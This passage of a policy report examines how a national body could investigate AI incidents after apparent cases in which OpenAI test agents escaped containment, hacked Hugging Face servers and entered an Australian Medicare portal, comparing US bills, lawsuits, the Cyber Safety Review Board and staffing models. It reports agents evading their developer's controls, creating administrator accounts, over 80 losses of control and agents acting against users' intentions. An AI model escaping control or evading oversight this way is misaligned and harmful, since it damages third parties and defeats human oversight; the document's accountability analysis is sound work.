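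In late September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can demand documents and sworn testimony, and its investigation could establish whether a company misled its customers about safety or treated them unfairly. The FTC would need to explain the AI agents' behaviour only as far as that helped to prove a violation, and a settlement could leave most of the evidence unpublished. The FTC can also order companies to supply information for a general study, and can then publish the results. Such a study would be closer to a safety investigation, but it is probably better suited to comparing many incidents than to reconstructing one.

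Parliamentary inquiries are more public but less precise. In *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, White reported that Kwon gave the Australian hearing details of new measures against rogue agents. The committee could put those promises on the record, but not test them. An MP also asked whether OpenAI's staff had used AI to write the notification email. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. According to Antena 3, a source later told Guardian Australia that AI had generated parts of the email. Kwon had not claimed to be certain, so this does not show that he misled anyone, but an investigator with access to the drafts could have settled the question quickly.

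The government documents tabled in November mainly showed delays and worries in Canberra. A parliament can usually get records from its own ministers more easily than from a foreign company, so it may learn more about how the government responded to an incident than about what caused it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken the strongest action. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and he sued the company on 16 November, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The state is seeking court-ordered changes, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up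 to US$2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

A lawsuit can reveal internal emails and require engineers to testify under oath. It can also make a company more guarded, because anything its staff admit may add to the damages. The ATSB's legal protection for compelled answers reduces this problem. OpenAI's engineers would have no comparable protection in Bonta's case, and if the company settled, the public might never see most of the evidence.

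The complaint revealed that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The company reported these cases itself, and not all of them were confirmed cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the subpoena prompted the disclosure. But METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern, and California's reporting law had not required OpenAI to report even that attack. Some of the cases may have been trivial and others may have come close to doing serious damage, but no independent investigator seems to have published an assessment of which were which.

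## Proposals for a national AI investigator

The United States has no national investigator for AI, so nobody was responsible for sorting the trivial cases from the serious ones among the 80 or more OpenAI had reported. The idea of creating one dates back to at least 2016, when the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a national algorithms safety board modelled on the NTSB.

After the attack on Hugging Face, campaigners first asked for one-off inquiries. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for a congressional investigation. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the administration for an independent investigation with outside auditors. A one-off inquiry doesn't need a new law, but whoever runs it has to find staff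 and arrange access while the evidence gets older.

Two bills introduced in the autumn, one in the Senate and one in the House of Representatives, would create a permanent board. Neither seems to have become law by late November. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

### Senator Markey's board

Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. The president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The NTSB has the same structure. ExecutiveGov reported that Markey's board could subpoena witnesses and evidence, would have to publish its findings and recommendations, and would not regulate anyone. OpenAI limited the reviewers from METR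 and Redwood to seven questions, which it could not have done with such a board.

The board would also examine breakdowns in regulatory oversight and in the response to incidents. A regulator may share the blame for an incident, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Davis-Besse.

Markey would add a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, similar to one in aviation. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots since 1976, and the FAA usually waives penalties for those who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Anonymity would probably protect AI developers less well than it protects pilots. Very few companies test tens of thousands of hacking agents at once, so a reader could often guess which one had sent the report.

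The board would cover only the cybersecurity part of AI safety, so it would not investigate a chatbot that encouraged a suicide or a medical model that recommended the wrong dose. Among federal systems, it would cover only civilian ones, which appears to exclude an uncontrolled agent on a military network.

The board's scope is less clear for attacks on private companies. ExecutiveGov says it includes non-federal systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure, so the Hugging Face attack would qualify if it counted as a major incident. SC Media describes a narrower scope, limited to hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. The attack would then qualify only if a website hosting AI models counted as critical infrastructure. That is a reasonable argument, since the US government counts information technology among its critical sectors, but a company that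 wanted to keep investigators out could contest it.

The Medicare portal belonged to a foreign government, so that incident would probably fall outside the board's scope under either description, even though an American company holds most of the evidence. The board's power to examine near misses might cover some of the cases where OpenAI lost control of agents but the agents did no known damage.

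### Arnold and Llerena's limits

Markey's bill has many of the features that Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, had asked for earlier that month. They argued that no federal agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

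Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, hire people who can examine AI systems, and bring in outside experts such as METR. They also suggested limits to protect developers, which Common Dreams quoted. Investigations should open "only upon clear triggers and be bound to the incident", the law should protect some confidential information, and one agency should have priority so that investigations do not overlap.

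With a clear trigger, a developer knows when to expect investigators and when to start preserving records. A clear trigger also makes it harder for a government to open an investigation to punish a company it dislikes. But limiting the investigation to the incident itself could be a mistake if it stopped investigators from tracing earlier causes. The ATSB traced the collision at Sea World to changes the operator had made to its business well before it.

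Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, and neglect management's decisions and the environment the company designed, may end up making the company's defence for it. A sensible rule would limit which incidents investigators could examine, but let them trace any cause of those incidents, including decisions by the developer's board.

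The objection about trade secrets is serious but manageable. An investigator might need the prompts, the agents' transcripts, the monitoring alerts and staff messages about them, but a public report would have to reproduce very little of this in full. The NTSB already receives aircraft manufacturers' trade secrets, and federal law restricts what it can disclose.

A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are more sensitive because a thief could use them to run a copy of the model. Investigators could examine them on the developer's premises without taking them away. A developer could ask a state investigator for redactions, but the investigator or a court would decide whether to make them.

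Duplicate investigations are already a problem. According to Nguyen and colleagues, by early November a Senate subcommittee, the FTC, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida all had inquiries touching on the attack. Giving one agency priority would only partly solve this. The NTSB, for example, normally has priority over other federal agencies but can't stop a state from suing. The main benefit would be making a single body responsible for securing the evidence first.

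### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, partly on the model of the NTSB. It could have up to 20 members from government and the private sector, and the department initially appointed 15, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Record counted three investigations, including one into a flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and one into the hacking group Lapsus$.

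The third concerned Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board reported in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of how the hackers got the key. The company admitted the mistake to the board in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

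The board criticised Microsoft without subpoena power, which is good evidence that an investigator doesn't need that power to criticise a very large company. But Microsoft, which sells a great deal to the federal government, chose to cooperate. The State Department had also found the intrusion in its own logs, so some of the evidence did not depend on Microsoft. An AI developer with fewer government customers might be less helpful, especially if only its own servers had recorded the incident. Neither the board nor Microsoft learned how the hackers got the key, and a subpoena could not have recovered the relevant logs because nobody had kept them.

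When the department was asking Congress to make the board permanent and give it subpoena power, The Washington Times (2024) noted that some members worked full-time for private companies. These members brought current expertise but also conflicts of interest. The deputy chair was a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft, so she recused herself from the Microsoft review. Recusal is workable when the board has 20 members and investigates one company at a time. It would be harder in AI, where a few developers employ many of the leading specialists and most have invested in, supplied or competed with one another. Letting a part-time member from one developer subpoena another's records would make these conflicts worse.

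The board's choice of cases also raised doubts. Biden's order had told it to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies broke into several federal agencies, but its first review was of Log4j, so the government avoided an early public examination of one of its worst failures.

In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all the board's members, who had been reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. That May, four Democratic senators asked the department to reinstate the board, complaining that the dismissals had "undermined cyber defense preparations", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Government Executive's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025) described the board as a well-intentioned but imperfect tool. The administration does not seem to have restored it.

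An executive order had created the board, so a new administration could dismiss all its members in a day. Markey's board would be established by statute, so only Congress could abolish it. That is a substantial improvement, but a president could still weaken the new board by leaving seats empty, as has happened at the Chemical Safety Board. President Trump also removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term had ended. Members of an AI board who expected similar treatment might hesitate to investigate a company close to the White House, or to clear one that was out of favour.

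### A House board inside the cyber agency

On 18 November, Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The board would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. It would have no power to regulate or enforce.

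In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) discusses the bill in the context of a series of recent technology outages. AI might therefore be a fairly small part of the board's work, and the board could spend its first year reviewing an outage unrelated to AI, such as a failed email service.

A majority of board members would have to vote to open each investigation, using published criteria. The vote would prevent one zealous member from starting a case alone, but it would also let a majority quietly decline an embarrassing one. That would be harder if the board had to give written reasons whenever it declined an incident that met its criteria. Regular congressional oversight, which the bill does provide for, might also help if members of Congress asked about the cases the board turned down.

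The proposals and the earlier board compare as follows:

| | Markey's board | Arnold and Llerena's body | House board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Major cyber incidents and near misses, with a focus on federal civilian systems and critical infrastructure | Serious AI incidents that meet clear triggers | Major cyber incidents, including AI-linked attacks, after a majority vote | Major cyber incidents, chosen mainly by officials |
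| Powers | Subpoenas | Compelled documents and testimony | Rules on access to information; no reported subpoena power | Requests only |
| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate | Left open, but with expert staff and outside help | The bill sets rules on membership and conflicts of interest | Up to 20 officials and private experts |
| Independence | A separate body with no regulatory role | A federal body, of a kind left open | Part of CISA, with no enforcement role | Part of the Department of Homeland Security |
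| Funding | Presumably a yearly sum from Congress | "Resources", with no amount | Presumably part of CISA's budget | From the department |
| Publication | Public findings and recommendations | A public account, with some confidential information protected | Recommendations, with sensitive material protected | Public reports on all three cases |

The House board's main weakness is its position inside CISA. CISA protects civilian government networks and advises private companies on security, so a serious incident may involve CISA's own mistakes. The board would then be investigating the agency that houses it, as South Africa's air accident investigators did.

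CISA has also lost about a third of its staff, falling from nearly 3,400 to roughly 2,200, according to a statement by the Democratic congressman James Walkinshaw relayed by Newsroom America. Senate appropriators have proposed more money and protection for its staffing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, but the agency may struggle to lend specialists to a new board.

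Another bill introduced the same day would let CISA pilot a programme to recruit AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and private companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. These recruits would help, but those who expected to return to a developer would have the same reason for caution as INPO's borrowed inspectors.

An AI investigator could be fairly small. The Chemical Safety Board spends at least US$290,000 a year per employee, and at that rate 30 people would cost about US$9 million a year. Computing for five investigations as large as METR and Redwood's would add US$2 million at list prices, for a total of US$11 million. The actual cost would probably be higher because AI specialists are expensive. Recruitment still seems a bigger obstacle than funding, since a board that could not match developers' salaries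 would compete with them for the same few hundred researchers.

### Liability and candour

The House board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine. ExecutiveGov makes the broader claim that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. These claims differ because a claimant can still use a report in court even if it doesn't say who was at fault. For protection like Australia's, the law would have to keep the report, and the answers it is based on, out of most trials.

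Suppose an engineer had dismissed the June alert at OpenAI because a manager had complained about too many interruptions. A safety investigator would want to know about that complaint. With California suing, the engineer's lawyer would probably advise saying as little as possible. An American company generally can't withhold documents on the grounds that they incriminate it, but an individual can refuse to answer an incriminating question unless the government grants immunity. So an investigator with subpoena power might obtain the alert but not learn why the engineer dismissed it.

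Protecting compelled answers would make the engineer more likely to talk, but it could deprive Hugging Face of evidence it needs to claim compensation. As a reasonable compromise, the law could protect interviews, as the ATSB's law does, and leave the company's logs, alerts and emails open to prosecutors and claimants. Companies might still write less down, as RAAus seems to have done after Farrell's death, so the law would also have to require them to keep certain records.

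### Bills that stop at reporting

Several other bills would tell the government that something had gone wrong without making anyone independent responsible for finding out why.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. The Commerce Department would decide which models were capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reportable events would include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, the theft of its weights, and signs that it could attack critical infrastructure. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours.

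Moran's bill suits AI better than California's law in one respect, because developers would have to report some dangerous behaviour before it hurt anyone. The Hugging Face attack would probably have had to be reported if Commerce had designated the research model. But developers would still explain their own incidents, and the bill's protections for sensitive information might prevent other developers from learning from them.

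*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the draft Great American AI Act, a 269-page bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to US$1 million a day. It would also bar states from regulating AI model development for three years.

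On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the part on oversight as the FRONTIER Act. The act would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. Commerce could use that power to stop a dangerous model quickly, but doing so would not establish how the danger had arisen. Having the power would also make Commerce a poor choice to investigate later, since one of the questions would be whether the department should have acted sooner.

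Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill as introduced would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. In November Trahan circulated a summary of a revised version that would keep more protective state laws, but the revised text had not appeared by 26 November. If Congress passed the original version without creating an investigator, states could be unable to demand better information about AI incidents.

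The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Developers would have to report incidents within 15 days and preserve a model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what it did, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. This evidence would be very useful to an investigator. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to other people. It might therefore not cover the attack on Hugging Face, although the sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

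If Congress passed both this bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act, one department would decide whether to shut a system down and would also house the board that later reviewed the incident.

Bill text from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) proposes an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Commerce Department. This proposal is harder to classify because the board's purpose, "to address artificial intelligence risks", is broader than investigating incidents and need not include it. The commerce secretary and the heads of agencies including CISA would choose the board's members, who would therefore be less independent than Markey's.

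### Australia, the European Union and Britain

Australia already has a national body for no-blame reviews of major cyber incidents, the Cyber Incident Review Board, created by the Cyber Security Act 2024. The board can demand documents from companies that refuse its requests, and an attack by an AI agent could plausibly fall within its scope. But a minister must approve the terms of reference for each review, whereas no minister can tell the ATSB how to run an investigation. The new AI safety regulator that the government has accepted would not fill this gap unless the law gave it an investigation unit separate from its enforcement staff.

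Under European Union AI Act rules that do not apply yet, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out the first investigation of a serious incident and correct the problem. Until it reports the incident to a regulator, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later examination of the causes. The duty to investigate resembles the one on American chemical plants, and the rule about evidence is a useful addition.

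Britain has legislated for a national investigator for one kind of AI. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who will examine incidents involving self-driving vehicles to reduce future risks, without deciding blame or liability. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027. The inspectors will not investigate chatbots or hacking agents. The AI Security Institute has the staff to study those, but no statutory power to compel a developer's cooperation.

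The American bills would have one board investigate everything from email outages to runaway AI agents. The British approach avoids this difficulty because investigators of self-driving car crashes can specialise in sensors, software and traffic. A similar law would be harder to write for general-purpose models, which can be involved in incidents as different as a bank fraud and a wrong diagnosis.

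### Whether the aviation model suits software

Critics can reasonably doubt that a method developed for aircraft will work for AI. Airliners fly for decades, so a report published two years after a crash can still prevent deaths on other aircraft of the same type. An AI developer may have replaced its model several times in those two years. The Cyber Safety Review Board took about eight months to complete its Microsoft review, which was fast by aviation standards, but an AI model can become outdated in eight months.

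This objection is strongest against findings about one model's behaviour. Many of the failures before the Hugging Face attack, such as unclear authority to stop a test and alerts that did not reach senior managers, could recur with any model. Investigators can also publish in stages. ICAO expects a preliminary report within 30 days of a serious air accident. An AI investigator could meet the same deadline and send urgent warnings to other developers sooner.

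The number of incidents is another difficulty. A country may have a few hundred air accidents a year, most of them obvious, while a single AI developer may run millions of sessions in which something minor goes wrong. No board could investigate them all, so an AI investigator would depend even more than the ATSB on choosing cases well from early reports.

An AI system's behaviour may also be harder to explain than a mechanical failure. Engineers can show that a panel came off because a bolt was missing. Nobody can yet trace an agent's decision through a large model with the same confidence, and the agent's written reasoning may be misleading. An investigator might have to conclude that a certain kind of training or instruction made the behaviour more likely, without proving that it caused a particular attack. Accident investigators make similar judgements about dead pilots, whose thoughts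 they can't examine.

AI incidents are easier to investigate than air crashes in one way, because investigators can repeat them if the developer has preserved the model and its test environment. They can change one instruction or remove the impossible tasks, run the test again many times, and count how often the agents attack. METR and Redwood couldn't do this, but a law could give a national investigator the power to require such reruns, under strict containment.

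Getting developers to follow the recommendations would be harder. The NTSB can't change the rules, but it can send its findings to the FAA, which can ground an aircraft type or order every airline to replace a part. No federal regulator has comparable authority over AI developers. Unless Congress created such a regulator, a board like Markey's would have to rely on publicity, pressure from customers, and developers' willingness to act on an investigation of another company's model.

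## A worked division of AI investigations between developers and the state

Even a well-funded AI board would have to leave most incidents to the developers. The division of work described here is an illustration that no government has adopted. Its figures are assumptions, though some can be checked against the records of air accident investigators.

The illustration builds on METR's proposal that outside researchers examine the worst incidents, but gives that role to a national investigator with legal powers.

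The division sorts incidents into three classes. A grave incident is one that did serious harm or came close to it. A serious incident is one in which a model got into someone else's system or evaded its developer's controls, but the likely harm was limited. A minor incident is any other incident that a developer has to report.

### Eight steps from report to follow-up

| Step | What the developer does | What the state does | How it can fail |
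|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | Reports within 72 hours of noticing the behaviour | Runs one office, staffed every day, for reports from developers and victims | Staff see the behaviour but don't realise they have to report it |
| 2. Sorting | Supplies the facts and suggests a class | Decides the class, counting harm that could easily have followed | The first account makes the incident sound smaller than it was |
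| 3. Evidence preservation | Keeps logs, transcripts, the model and the test environment | Orders what to keep and for how long, and inspects the copies | The evidence disappears before the report, or during the clean-up |
| 4. Choice of lead investigator | Leads serious and minor cases | Leads grave cases | Developer, contractor and victim each expect another to lead |
| 5. Conflict check | Declares which of its own decisions may have contributed | Compares the declaration with the records | The developer overlooks or hides a decision |
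| 6. Takeover | Hands over its files and supplies technical advisers | Replaces the developer's lead investigator | The state has nobody free |
| 7. Publication | Publishes its report on each serious case and may request redactions | Publishes its own reports and its reviews, and rules on redactions | The report appears after the model has gone out of use |
| 8. Follow-up | Answers recommendations within 90 days and shows what it changed | Checks the changes and warns other developers | The developer refuses, and no regulator can make it act |

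The ATSB's directors already meet at 1.30 every working afternoon to sort through new occurrences. About three of the 50 to 70 notifications that arrive each day concern accidents or serious incidents. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), in *Efficiency of the Investigation of Transport Accidents and Safety Occurrences*, judged these meetings efficient and effective. An AI investigator would need different criteria. The ATSB's *Corporate Plan 2025-26* (2025) lists the safety of passengers and crew, significant damage to public infrastructure and the effect on the national economy, but an AI agent can spend days inside a company's servers without affecting any of these.

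Some of the evidence an investigation needs may never have been recorded. The transcripts OpenAI gave its outside reviewers showed roughly when each agent had started and stopped, but not the time of each action. OpenAI told the reviewers it could not reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to check the clock. Most of the transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the temporary computing environments had reset themselves. A preservation order issued after an incident can't fill such gaps, so the law would have to set a minimum standard for logs in advance.

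Cleaning up after an incident can also destroy evidence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how staff responded to the July alert by deleting 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, wiping and reinstalling the compromised machines, and starting to rebuild the whole cluster. These are normal and sensible ways to remove an intruder, but wiping a machine erases the traces of what the intruder did unless someone copies the disk first. The duty to preserve evidence should therefore let a developer contain an attack immediately, as long as it makes copies wherever that would not prolong the danger.

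How long developers should keep routine logs depends partly on privacy, since transcripts may contain users' personal information. The EU's AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but it does not cover research models that a company never puts on the market. Six months seems a reasonable minimum for those models too. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the Medicare incident, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could have had none left to examine. Once an incident is reported, the developer should keep the relevant logs until the case closes.

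METR also wants outside investigators to be able to analyse the training data of the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The developer would also have to keep that data and an encrypted copy of any model too dangerous to leave running.

The state must be able to take over an investigation after a review, because a reviewer who sees only what the developer selected may not know what is missing. The reviewers and OpenAI later established that the first 285 or so transcripts OpenAI supplied contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. In the illustration, the state would take over the investigation if a developer withheld the rest.

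### Three rules from earlier failures

Three rules would apply throughout:

1. The state leads when the developer's own decision to test or release a model may be a cause.
2. The developer must disclose internal dissent and relevant records, whether or not anyone asks for them.
3. No body may stop investigating until a successor has the money to take over.

The rule on who leads comes from the Farrell case, where RAAus was investigating a death that followed its own licensing decision. Applied literally, the rule would have the state lead almost every investigation, because every incident involving a released model follows from a decision to release it. A workable version would apply when someone had a specific reason to question the decision at the time, such as a failed test, a security alert or an engineer's objection. It would also apply when the developer had deliberately removed a safeguard.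 Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had switched off protections it uses in its commercial products, to see how far its agents could go.

Under this rule, the people who understand the system best would lose control of the inquiry but could still take part in it, as manufacturers do in the NTSB's party system. This answers the objection that the rule removes them from the cases that are hardest to understand.

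The disclosure rule also comes from the Farrell case, in which RAAus held a written analysis that the court had not known to request. An AI developer would have to hand over alerts, records of similar earlier incidents, and messages in which staff objected to a test or a launch. It could keep its lawyers' advice private, but not the facts that technical experts found while working for those lawyers.

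Staff might respond by putting fewer objections in writing, so whenever someone decides to continue a test after a security alert, the law should also require a short record of that person's name and reasons.

The rule against stopping exists because RAAus withdrew from investigating fatal accidents and left them to the police. This rule could conflict with the rule on who leads, since an organisation with a conflict of interest should step aside quickly. To resolve this, a developer with a conflict of interest would give up the lead at once but would have to keep preserving evidence, paying for tests and making its engineers available until the new investigator had started work. If the developer went bankrupt, its records would pass to the state.

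The same rule would constrain the state less, because a legislature can cut a budget. The Trump administration dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in the middle of an investigation. A reserve fund covering a year of casework would give the next government or a court time to react, and a public list of open cases would at least show which ones had been abandoned.

### The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare portal

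An OpenAI team noticed on 26 May that agents had reached the internet. Under the 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report this by 29 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The state would probably have classed the incident as serious. OpenAI would have led the investigation and secured the logs, and a state reviewer would have checked its work. This might have prevented the attack if the reviewer had asked how the agents got out and whether they could do it again. But the reviewer might have accepted OpenAI's assurance that it had fixed the problem, or the team might not have thought the behaviour worth reporting.

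The 27 June alert would have led to another report. The on-call advice to continue the test would have failed the conflict check, so the state would have taken over in late June or early July. OpenAI would have had to copy its old package service before rebuilding it on 5 July.

If the attack had happened anyway, the state would have classed it as grave. According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The state's inquiry would have gone back to May. OpenAI set its outside reviewers a period starting on 26 June, but almost all the data they saw dated from 7 July or later, so they had little evidence about the earlier warnings. METR could still have analysed the transcripts as a contractor to the state.

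If the state had published a preliminary report 30 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it would have appeared on 19 August, only a week before OpenAI and the outside reviewers published theirs on 26 August. The main benefit would have been a broader investigation, with a final report covering the test, the warnings and OpenAI's safeguards. At the follow-up step, the state could also have tested OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the agents sooner.

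The Medicare incident would have needed much less work. OpenAI had a record of it by 12 August and would have had to report it by 15 August, nearly four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. An office staffed every day would have forwarded the report the same day. The state would have classed the incident as serious and let OpenAI lead the investigation, because there was no sign that the agent had accessed patients' records. OpenAI and Services Australia would both have had to keep their logs, since each had evidence the other lacked.

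The conflict check would then have focused on why an agent doing ordinary research had entered a non-public system. If OpenAI's staff had seen similar behaviour before and released the agent anyway, the state would have taken over the investigation. OpenAI's slowness in telling the government was a separate failure that did not cause the breach, so the state would have examined it in its review rather than taking over the investigation because of it. The review would also have had to cover the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office, so no official involved in that delay could have conducted it.

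Australia would have had difficulty forcing a Californian company to cooperate. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the country's parliamentary committee heard from OpenAI's strategy chief in October, but Altman did not appear. In aviation, the manufacturer's country addresses this problem by sending a representative to the investigation. An American AI investigator could likewise send a representative and use its own powers to obtain the developer's records for Australia.

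### How many investigators the state would need

The number of investigators needed is the total person-days of work in a year (cases multiplied by person-days per case, summed) divided by the days each investigator works in a year. This example assumes 400 reports a year and 200 working days per investigator.

| Work for the state | Cases | Days per case | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading grave cases | 10 | 600 | 6,000 |
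| Reviewing serious cases led by developers | 60 | 15 | 900 |
| Taking over some of those serious cases | 6 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Recording and checking minor cases | 330 | 1 | 330 |
| Total | 400 reports | | 9,030 |

Dividing 9,030 by 200 gives about 45 investigators. The NTSB handles more than 1,200 aviation events a year with fewer than 100 investigative staff, according to *Fly By*, an article from the Arnolt Center, an American centre for investigative journalism. That is at least 12 events per person, compared with about nine here.

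Suppose the state could afford only 20 investigators, who could work 4,000 days in total. Reviews and records would take 1,230 of those days, leaving 2,770, which is enough for four grave cases and one takeover, with 70 days to spare. The remaining six grave cases and five takeovers would have no state investigator, and in many of them the developer would have a conflict of interest.

Cancelling the reviews would free enough time for one more grave case and one more takeover, but the state uses the reviews to find out which cases to take over. Overtime would not help much either. In 1999 the NTSB's aviation investigators averaged 50 hours a week, and 60 after a major crash (Los Angeles Times, 1999). If 20 AI investigators worked 50 hours a week instead of 40, they could handle only one more grave case and one more takeover.

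Investigating all 16 cases less deeply might be better. Each would then get about 173 days, more than the ATSB's average for its most demanding regular class of investigation, so the results could still be useful.

The actual time spent investigating air accidents varies widely. ANAO found that over five years the ATSB's "complex" investigations averaged 150 days of investigators' time, "defined" ones, which have a narrower scope, 82 days, and short ones 13 days. The bureau expected to spend one day on each brief, which mostly summarises what people have reported. The assumptions of 15 days for a review and one for a minor case are therefore close to Australian practice.

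The figure of 600 days for a grave case is harder to justify. It is four times the ATSB's average for a complex investigation, but it may be well below the NTSB's average for a major accident. The FAA's *Aviation Accident Investigation Costs* puts the average cost of a major NTSB investigation at US$1.34 million, including estimated overheads. At the rate the FAA uses for its own inspectors, that would pay for nearly 1,400 days. The true number is lower because some of the money goes on travel and tests. The same calculation gives about 48 days for a light-aircraft accident if the NTSB visits the scene and 12 if it doesn't.

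The outside review of the Hugging Face attack took 18 person-days at OpenAI, plus several weeks of drafting and revision, but it covered only part of what a state inquiry would. A full inquiry could plausibly take 600 person-days, or three people working for a year, though nobody has done one yet.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Days | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,030 | 45 |
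| 20 grave cases instead of 10 | 15,030 | 75 |
| 150 days for each grave case instead of 600 | 4,530 | 23 |
| 20 takeovers instead of 6 | 13,230 | 66 |
| 30 days for each review instead of 15 | 9,930 | 50 |
| 660 minor cases instead of 330 | 9,360 | 47 |
| 150 days of casework a year per investigator instead of 200 | 9,030 | 60 |

The number of grave cases affects the staffing estimate most, because these cases account for two-thirds of the work. The assumed ten a year may be too many. The NTSB completed 24 major investigations of accidents that happened over seven financial years, or between three and four a year. With three grave AI cases a year, the state would need about 24 investigators.

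Takeovers come next, and their number depends largely on how widely the state applies the rule about testing and release decisions. If the rule covered a third of the serious cases instead of a tenth, the state would need 21 more investigators. A government that adopted the rule without paying for the staff could not provide the independent investigations it had promised.

Minor reports have little effect on staffing, even if the assumption of one day each is too low. FAA inspectors average 14 hours on an incident, or nearly two days. At two days per case, the AI investigator would need 47 people. A country can therefore require reports of a wide range of minor incidents without adding many staff, which is useful because nobody knows how many such incidents there are. METR's survey of internal models at four developers, published in May, documented 44 cases in which agents had deliberately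 acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI alone has reported more than 80 losses of control to California. The two counts may overlap, but they make 400 reports a year believable.

Two hundred working days is probably optimistic, since investigators also train, give evidence and supervise recruits. The 17 investigators the ATSB hired in 2017–18 needed 12 to 18 months to become competent, and experienced colleagues had to take time away from cases to teach them. The bureau expected each lead investigator to run two cases at once, but in November 2018 they were running three on average and one was running six. Investigators with that many cases would struggle to take over another investigation the next morning.

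First estimates also tend to be too low. Before 2017, the ATSB allowed 44 days for a complex investigation. It raised this to 80, but the work still took 150. Publication was also delayed, and the complex investigations it finished in the first half of 2018 had taken almost three years on average.

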